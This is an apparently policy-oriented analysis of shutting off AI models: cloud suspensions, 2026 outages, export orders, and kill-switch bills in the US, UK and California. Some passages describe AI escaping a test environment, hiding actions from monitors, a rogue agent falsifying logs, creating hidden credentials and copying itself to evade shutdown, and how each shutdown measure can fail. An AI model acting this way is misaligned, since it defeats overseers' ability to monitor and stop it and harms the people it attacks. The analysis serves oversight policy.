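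Microsoft's careful approach took time, and the Israeli military unit appears to have used that time to move its data. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the data appears to have left the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's first article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. If the account is right, the unit had already emptied the storage by the time Microsoft disabled it.

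| Customer | Time to the cut-off | What the provider disabled | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | One to two days from notice | All AWS services | Put up a minimal site on a Russian-owned service |
| Nayara Energy | At most ten days from the sanctions | Email, tools and access to data | Sued, and had its services back within about two days |
| Israeli military unit | Weeks from the first report | Chosen storage and AI subscriptions | Reportedly moved its data before the cut |

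An official who wants to stop an AI developer within an hour would not have the weekend that AWS had or the weeks that Microsoft had. A developer who was warned could copy a finished model to another provider, as the unit apparently did with its recordings. A warning would also give a hospital time to prepare, so the official would have to choose whom to tell. The official could tell the hospital only that an AI service may fail, without saying which one.

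These three cases made news because the customers were prominent or went to court. Ordinary suspensions for unpaid bills or fraud rarely attract attention. The three cases are therefore better evidence that account-level cuts can be precise than of how often such cuts go wrong.

### The customer's own customers

When AWS suspended Parler's account, everyone who used Parler lost the service. An AI developer's users include banks and hospitals, so suspending only the developer's account would still stop a hospital's note-taking program that relies on the developer's AI.

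The effect of a suspension depends on which account the provider suspends. AWS keeps the models it hosts for developers in accounts that its staff control, so a hospital that uses a model through AWS might keep access when AWS suspends the developer's account. That would protect the hospital, but if the model itself is the danger, it would also defeat the official's purpose. Suspending that account and also blocking access through AWS stops the model and everything in the hospital that depends on it.

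None of the three suspended customers supplied AI to anyone else, so other evidence is needed to estimate the harm from cutting off a customer that does. The best available evidence is a series of failures in 2026 in which AI models became unavailable.

### The Claude outages of August 2026

Anthropic's Claude models had several outages that month, which Haranas counts together as one of the year's ten biggest cloud outages. The longest began at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time on 5 August and affected Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All four were back by 12:07 p.m. (McNeal, 2026, *Is Claude down for you?*). The data on the shorter outages in the table comes from Anthropic's report on 24 August, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and from NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, which takes its times from Anthropic's status page.

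| Date | Start (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | About 07:00 | About 9 hours |
| 18 August | 16:21 | 2 h 5 min |
| 19 August | 09:43 | 51 min |
| 20 August | 18:32 | 29 min |
| 20 August | 19:16 | 27 min |
| 24 August | 04:50 | 2 h 46 min |

These total nearly 16 hours, or about 2 per cent of the month. A bank that ran every payment through Claude would have had trouble on at least five days.

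"Outage" often overstates what happened, though. Anthropic describes most of these events as "elevated errors", which means that some requests failed and others succeeded. In an incident two months earlier, on 16 June, the error rate was only about 10 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). How much that matters depends on how a customer has written its program. If failures are independent and the program tries each request up to three times, the chance that all three fail is

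0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand, and a clerk would barely notice. An agent that makes 20 requests in a row and gives up at the first failure would finish only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its tasks. Real failures tend to cluster, so retries probably help less than this.

A model can also keep running while many users are unable to reach it. On 29 September 2026, a fault prevented many people from signing in to Claude or starting new chats, while existing conversations mostly worked. Anthropic asked users who were signed in not to sign out (*Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026)). A hospital that could not sign in would have been affected much as if the service had been shut off. But an official who blocked sign-ins in order to stop the model would have achieved very little, because anyone already connected could carry on.

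These failures also did not affect some customers whom an official's order would cut off. Anthropic lists its own website, its programming interface and two of its tools as affected on 24 August, but not the copies of Claude that cloud companies run for their customers. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon may have noticed nothing, but an order to shut off the model everywhere would cut off that bank too.

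### Three chatbots on one morning

A customer who loses one model can try a competitor's. That was harder on 3 September 2026 because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' differing explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

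Anthropic rents computing from SpaceXAI in Memphis, so one fault may well have disrupted both Grok and Claude. Nobody has confirmed that, and OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate problem.

The possibility matters to anyone who keeps a second model as a fallback. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours a year.

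If a hospital's two AI models run in the same building and fail together, both could be down for up to 88 hours a year. When choosing the second model, the hospital would need to know where each one runs, but cloud companies often keep that secret, according to the site surveys.

Software firms were probably the most directly affected that morning, because Claude Code and Codex, two rival programming tools, were both failing. Switching from one to the other might not have helped. Developers could still write code by hand, though more slowly, and their firms' customers would hardly have noticed a lost hour.

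Google's Gemini had a large failure in 2026, which Haranas also ranks in the year's top ten. Few public details exist about its effects on banks or hospitals.

### Why the record of harm is thin

Accounts of the Claude outages describe errors, affected models and repair times, but not refused payments or delayed treatment. By contrast, Revolut itself reported disrupted card payments when Google's London zone lost power.

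The contrast is some evidence that essential services could do without Claude for a few hours in August. The 5 August outage lasted from about 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. London time, so British offices had trouble with Claude for a whole working day. The 24 August outage was a less demanding test, because it happened in the middle of the American night and ended by 8:36 a.m. in London.

However, a lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that none occurred. A customer whose card payment fails notices at once and complains, but when a hospital's AI fails to flag a scan, the scan waits in the ordinary queue and perhaps nobody connects the delay with an outage. In August 2026 ECRI, which runs a network for reporting problems in patient care, expanded that network to cover AI errors and malfunctions. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, describes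 this as an attempt to fill a critical gap in clinical data. Until such reports accumulate, hospitals could be losing more in these outages than anyone has recorded.

### Using AI and needing it

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81 per cent of physicians use AI, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). This is weak evidence that a shut-off would cripple hospitals, because the survey figure measures use, not the effects of losing AI, and can include a doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy a letter.

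Garewal's analysis covers AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes, and AI in billing. If the scribe stops, the doctor types the notes and sees fewer patients or goes home late. If the billing program stops, claims pile up and the hospital is paid later. Neither outage stops treatment that day. A program that decides which scans a radiologist reads first affects treatment more directly, though the radiologist can go back to reading them in order of arrival.

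A task halts without the model if the next step requires the model's answer and no other source can supply it. Whether that happens depends as much on how the software is written as on the field, such as medicine or finance. Losing the model's fraud check halts the bank's payments if the payment program waits for a score before approving anything, but not if the program waits half a second and then applies an older rule.

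Banks appear to be taking on more risk. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that as banks build AI deeper into their operations, an accurate model is no longer enough, and the harder engineering problem is keeping AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them fails. Sandle is making an argument about design and does not count how many banks have this problem.

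In government, access to AI is spreading faster than information about how much agencies rely on it. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, expanded an agreement that gives them a 40 per cent discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase (FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026)). An agency on those terms could use Claude for a few summaries a month or for every benefit claim it handles, so access alone doesn't show how much it relies on Claude.

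Comparable survey figures that separate the use of AI for drafting and search from tasks that would stop without it are hard to find for banks, hospitals or government. A regulator could easily collect them by asking each firm which of its processes would stop within an hour, a day or a month if every outside AI model became unavailable. The EU's registers of IT contracts already cover the right financial firms, but a contract doesn't show how a bank would manage without the service it buys.

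### The June 2026 shut-off

Unlike the outages, which were short and accidental, the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was deliberate and lasted much longer. By 13 June the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On 1 July the government was lifting the controls, and both models were expected back (Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The models were therefore unavailable for at least 18 days, about 48 times as long as the 5 August outage.

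This worked well as a selective shut-off, because Anthropic stopped two models and kept the rest of its business going. Its status report for 16 June, in the middle of those 18 days, lists errors on Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and its Sonnet models, which shows they were still in use. No cloud provider had to close a building or suspend an account.

The episode was also a mild test of how much users depend on AI models. A hospital whose software used Fable 5 could have switched to an Opus model, perhaps with somewhat worse summaries, or to a competitor's model. Anyone using Mythos 5, a specialist cybersecurity model, to look for flaws in their own systems may have had a harder time finding a substitute. The episode therefore shows that users could go without the best models for weeks while they still had the second best, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they lost all of them.

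### Washington's break with Anthropic

A planned withdrawal by a large user would fill part of that gap, and the US government came close to such a withdrawal. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military might use Claude. By 23 June, parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The timing was poor because the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

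During the withdrawal, some parts of the government were giving up Claude while others were being encouraged to buy more of it. In early September, Pentagon official Emil Michael said the designation still stood, just after the commerce secretary had suggested that Anthropic and the president were "in tune" (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026)). The wider discount for federal agencies came in October.

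Agencies have published very little about how many programs they had to change when they stopped using Claude, which models replaced it, how long the work took, or which tasks they dropped. Those details would be useful, because a department that replaces a model on a timetable learns more about its own dependence than it could from any survey. But even a full account would describe a move from one supplier to another, and the official's order might leave no supplier to move to.

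### Hours and weeks

Even if the provider carries out the order without disturbing any other account, the bank and the hospital still have to work without the model, and a more precise shutoff would not help them.

A simple calculation shows why the August outages are a poor guide to a long shut-off. Let *m* be the share of the usual work that staff can do by hand and *t* the length of the shut-off. Then

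*backlog* = (1 − *m*) × *t*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital's staff can do 80 per cent of the usual billing by hand and have 10 per cent spare capacity once the model returns. A nine-hour outage leaves 1.8 hours' worth of work undone, which they clear in 18 hours. An 18-day shut-off leaves 3.6 days' worth, which takes them 36 days to clear. The hospital would hardly notice the nine-hour outage, but the 18-day shut-off might leave it short of cash for nearly two months. Some work, such as card payments, cannot wait in a queue at all.

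The harm from losing fraud checks could grow faster than the formula suggests, because criminals respond. A bank might handle a million card payments a day, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent. If the check were off for an afternoon, the bank would probably let most payments through and accept the losses, because refusing a full day's payments would block 999,000 legitimate ones to stop 1,000 fraudulent ones. After a week, criminals would know the check was off. If fraud then rose tenfold, to 10,000 payments a day, the bank might have to start refusing whole classes of payment.

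Staff would adapt in the meantime, but they may adapt more slowly the longer they have relied on the model. A hospital that has used AI scribes for only a year still employs doctors who remember writing their own notes, but one that has used them for ten years may not. A shut-off of the same length could therefore do more harm in 2036 than in 2026.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that customers can cope without an AI service for hours, but the evidence that they can cope for weeks comes only from cases where another model was available. Even on 3 September, OpenAI fixed its first routing error 34 minutes after it began. A hospital could run a longer test without an emergency by turning off every AI model it uses for a week, one department at a time, and recording which work stopped, which slowed and how many extra hours staff worked.

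## Legal powers to shut off AI, and what they spare

An official who knows exactly how to stop a model may have no legal power to order it, or may only have the power to shut down the whole building. The US government has used a legal order to take frontier AI offline once, in June 2026, and it relied on export law. Politicians in Washington, London and Sacramento have proposed powers specifically for shutting off AI. The proposals differ in what they would let officials shut off, and most contain little that would protect a bank or hospital whose computing runs on the same site.

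### Export law as an off switch

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The government has not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

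Export controls are poorly suited to a running model. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the developer's servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software either, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to cover it.

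The letter barred only foreigners, so a company that could sort its users by nationality would have kept both models running for Americans. An official who wanted to stop the model itself, or an agent already running on a server in Virginia, could not rely on the same letter.

The order applied to specific models and spared other cloud customers, but the models' own users had no known exemption at first. On 26 June, after two weeks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. If officials drew up such a list beforehand, a hospital on it could keep its access without interruption, provided the danger came from who was using the model and not from the model itself.

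### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would replace this improvised approach with a power for the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917.

It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This plainly includes the largest AI developers, and it could include a cloud company that runs a developer's model as a hosted AI model service. A provider that only rents accelerators to the developer probably does not "operate" the model, so the official could not use this power to make the provider suspend the developer's account.

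The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk. It is the most selective of the proposals because these measures act on the model or the accounts that use it, and none requires turning off a building.

The bill also contains the best idea for protecting services that call a model. When the department writes its rules, it must consider graduated measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. One is to move work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Under such a rule, a hospital's note-taking program might switch to last year's model within minutes. This would not help if the official wanted all of a developer's models stopped. The hospital would then need a manual fallback, which no developer can build for it.

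The department must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules. A separate part of the bill lets the department, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This wording does not require the action to be proportionate to the harm a shut-off would cause, so a grave incident could justify a complete shutdown even if thousands of clinics used the model.

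A further problem is that the department can act only after it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds have a much lower threshold, such as an AI hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last kind could include a customer service agent that issues unauthorised refunds. The official might therefore have to wait for a disaster in one case, and have grounds to shut down a widely used model over something minor in another.

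The definition also leaves out anything that happens during structured testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sponsors cite this incident as a reason for the bill, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The sponsors also cite the June order, which followed a demonstration that somebody could get past Fable's safeguards. Such a demonstration would not clearly count as a covered incident either.

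After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders, which can take another five days, and if the department doesn't reply, the request counts as refused. Only the company may appeal, so a hospital that lost its model by mistake could wait a week for the department to answer the company's petition. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

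The penalties are large but may not be enough to make a company comply. A company that defies an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. The attorney general could also sue to force compliance, but that would take longer than an hour. A company that breaks the rules because of a technical defect commits no violation if it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception might cover a shut-off that failed because nobody had tested it.

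### Amendment NC12 in the UK

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a new clause in the government's bill, and eleven other MPs backed it, including two Conservatives.

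The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, which closing a large mixed site could also cause. The clause does not require the minister to weigh the disruption from a shutdown, or to try stopping the AI systems before closing the data centre.

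The safeguards mostly make the minister accountable to Parliament and the courts. Within seven days of a direction, the minister must report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. If the minister enforces the rules by closing premises or turning off systems, the operator can apply to the High Court, which may change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. As in the American bill, these rights belong to the company that received the order and not to its customers, so a bank with servers in the building would have to rely on the operator to go to court.

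NC12 does better on preparation. Its regulations would have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. During the London outage, an automatic safeguard blocked staff who were trying to switch the site's power, which shows why exercises matter. If operators had to practise stopping AI systems alone as well as shutting down whole buildings, the exercises could also provide the missing evidence about mixed sites.

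Another requirement could prolong a joint shut-off. Before a data centre resumes operations, its operator would have to follow a "post-mortem" process, including reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent a repeat. This is sensible for the AI, but at a mixed site the hospital's records would also stay offline until the operator had finished, on top of the hours that storage takes to recover from a power cut. NC12 has no rule letting other customers' work restart first, which would avoid this delay.

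The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026, and the bill went to the Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a revised version, which is in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August. A Lords grand committee does not vote, so an amendment passes there only if nobody objects.

The revised version extends the duties from data centre operators to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, and sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for breaching them. The extension makes the powers more selective, because a minister could prepare to direct the developer without closing the data centre. But the redrafting moved the subsections without updating the references between them. Read literally, the duty to tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court now refers to the subsection on prison terms and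 fines instead of the one on closing premises. Parliament's drafters could easily correct this error, but in the August text it undermines the main protection for anyone on the site.

### California

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to requiring whoever shuts off a model to consider the effect on hospitals. Its duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure would have applied at the time of the shutdown, when it could still change the outcome. But the words "as appropriate" made the duty weak, and a developer may know that a hospital has an account without knowing whether the hospital uses it for letters or for scans.

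The governor returned to the subject after a summer of incidents involving AI outside human control. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Five days later he named four advisers, including the law and AI professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists a proposal to make companies develop an emergency shut-off for frontier models and another to place independent assessors inside the companies.

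Governor Newsom's office released its recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that they would go further than a duty on companies by letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems the officials consider dangerous.

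The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. If it revived the shutdown provision without the 2024 clause on critical infrastructure, hospitals would have less protection than under the bill the governor vetoed. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, a California order could also stop a model that a clinic in Ohio relies on, and Ohio would have no part in the decision.

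### Cutting the power lawfully

All the American proposals assume that the developer can still stop its own model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what US authorities could do if the developer can't. It ranks the possible responses on a six-rung ladder, with disconnection from the electricity grid at the top because it is the least precise and the most costly. In the table below, the first three columns summarise the ladder, and the last is an inference about the effects on other customers.

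| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials that nobody knows about | Other work on the same connection or account |
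| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Every product that calls the model |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | All work in the building that cannot fail over |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Many firms must act, and one missed path is enough to defeat it | Everything that reaches users through the building |
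| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power starts, or the AI uses computing abroad | Nothing while the generators run; then everything |

In the report's central example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware, so the third rung fails. The agent has also created credentials that nobody has a full list of, so the second rung fails too.

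The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not work in this case either. The firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the model, and the developer does earn that much but cannot access the agent. The department could widen its definition of a covered company by rule, but it would have to foresee such a case.

An official might then consider cutting power to the building, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains part of the reason, which is that the rules for the power grid do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site. Nor were they written for a danger that arises inside a computing facility and harms people thousands of miles away. If the companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order,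 and the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge rules.

Even a lawful order to the utility to cut power might not shut down a data centre. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An order would have to cover the operator's generators too, and even then it could not shut off the agent without also shutting off the hospital's records.

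The report covers only American law, and the finding concerns a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that somebody can identify. If civilisation were threatened, the report accepts, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. The finding also matters only if the operator refuses to act or cannot be reached, since no law prevents a willing operator from turning off its own machines, though its contracts with other customers might make it hesitate. Within those limits, the conclusion seems sound. It matters most for smaller sites, which could host such an AI and are more numerous and less visible than the big campuses. Many of them lease space to several firms, so closing one would disrupt its other tenants.

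Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is fair to the American bill, which leaves nearly all the engineering to later rules, but less fair to the British amendment, which covers equipment, secure channels and exercises.

### Powers made for electricity shortages

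Governments and grid operators have some authority over data centres' power supply, but it is meant for electricity shortages. During the winter storm of 2026, a US order covered data centres in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Such orders leave the sites' own generators running, which keeps both hospital records and AI systems online.

Under an agreement for interruptible supply, the customer usually decides what to turn down, as in the voluntary trials, so it can pause training and keep payments running. This is a good model for sparing essential services because the outsider sets how much to cut and the operator, who knows what is on each rack, chooses the machines. But the operator may choose to keep a dangerous AI running, so the arrangement can't be relied on to stop one.

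In October 2026, US federal regulators rejected one plan to make data centres bear more responsibility during electricity shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026). Even if such a plan were adopted, an official could not safely rely on it in an AI emergency, because a power to reduce demand when electricity is short gives no obvious authority to disconnect one site when electricity is plentiful.

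### Who should hold the power

Critics of government shut-off powers draw most of their evidence from the events of June 2026. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever somebody reports a flaw. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but the process poor. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic described a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws the government already knew about. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

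The Washington think tank CEPA argues that the order also did some harm to people it was meant to protect, because cyber defenders had been using the models to find weaknesses before attackers did. This is the clearest claim so far that a deliberate model-level shut-off damaged a protective service, though CEPA does not count the flaws that went unfound. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about business continuity under the AI Kill Switch Act.

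The strongest claim comes from a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A kill switch could cause a disaster in at least two ways. An attacker might seize the switch and use it, or an official might use it in good faith on a model that the power grid had come to depend on. The second possibility is a stronger reason to control how far essential services depend on one model than to leave the model without a switch, because accidents can also take a model offline, as happened to Claude several times in August 2026.

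Others accept that somebody must hold the power to shut off AI and ask how to divide it. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* observes that concentrating the power in a few people invites political or commercial abuse, while spreading it among too many makes it useless in an emergency. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies proportionate to them. Such remedies would also help the hospital, since most steps short of a shutdown leave it with some service.

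Supporters reply that the events of June are their best argument too. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly", and presents the bill as providing clear authority and a process for using it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, adds that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down, and that Congress should act before a crisis. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the power to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

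The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their models, which few critics oppose, but it is weaker evidence of whether they want the Department of Homeland Security to decide on shutdowns.

The supporters have the stronger argument on process, up to a point. The bill requires a finding by named officials, a report to Congress and a route to court, whereas the June letter came with no published standard. The bill's requirement that particular accounts can be suspended might also have made a narrower response possible. But the bill leaves the older power in place, so a future administration could still send another export letter if the new procedure seemed too slow or the evidence too thin.

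Neither side pays much attention to the bank and the hospital at the mixed site, although small changes to the texts would protect them. The American bill could require the department to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure before each order, as it must when writing its rules. The British amendment could require a minister to stop only the AI systems where possible, and otherwise to let other customers restart first. Both could let an essential service ask for an exemption without waiting for the AI company to appeal.

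| Instrument | Status | Cut point | Protection for essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order to Anthropic | Issued 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June | Model | None published; vetted users regained one model after two weeks |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 | Model, or accounts that use it | Department considers disruption when writing rules, with no such duty for emergency orders |
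| Amendment NC12, UK Commons | Bill went to the Lords without it | Building, or AI systems in it | None for other users of the site |
| Revised clause, UK Lords | Tabled for grand committee by 14 August 2026 | Building, or AI deployed on a substantial scale | None for other users of the site |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Model | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure, "as appropriate" |
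| California order and recommendations | Order issued September 2026; recommendations released in November | Frontier models and other AI systems | Depends on any law that follows |
| US orders to data centres in power shortages | Used in the winter storm of 2026 | Grid supply to the site | Generators can keep everything running, AI included |
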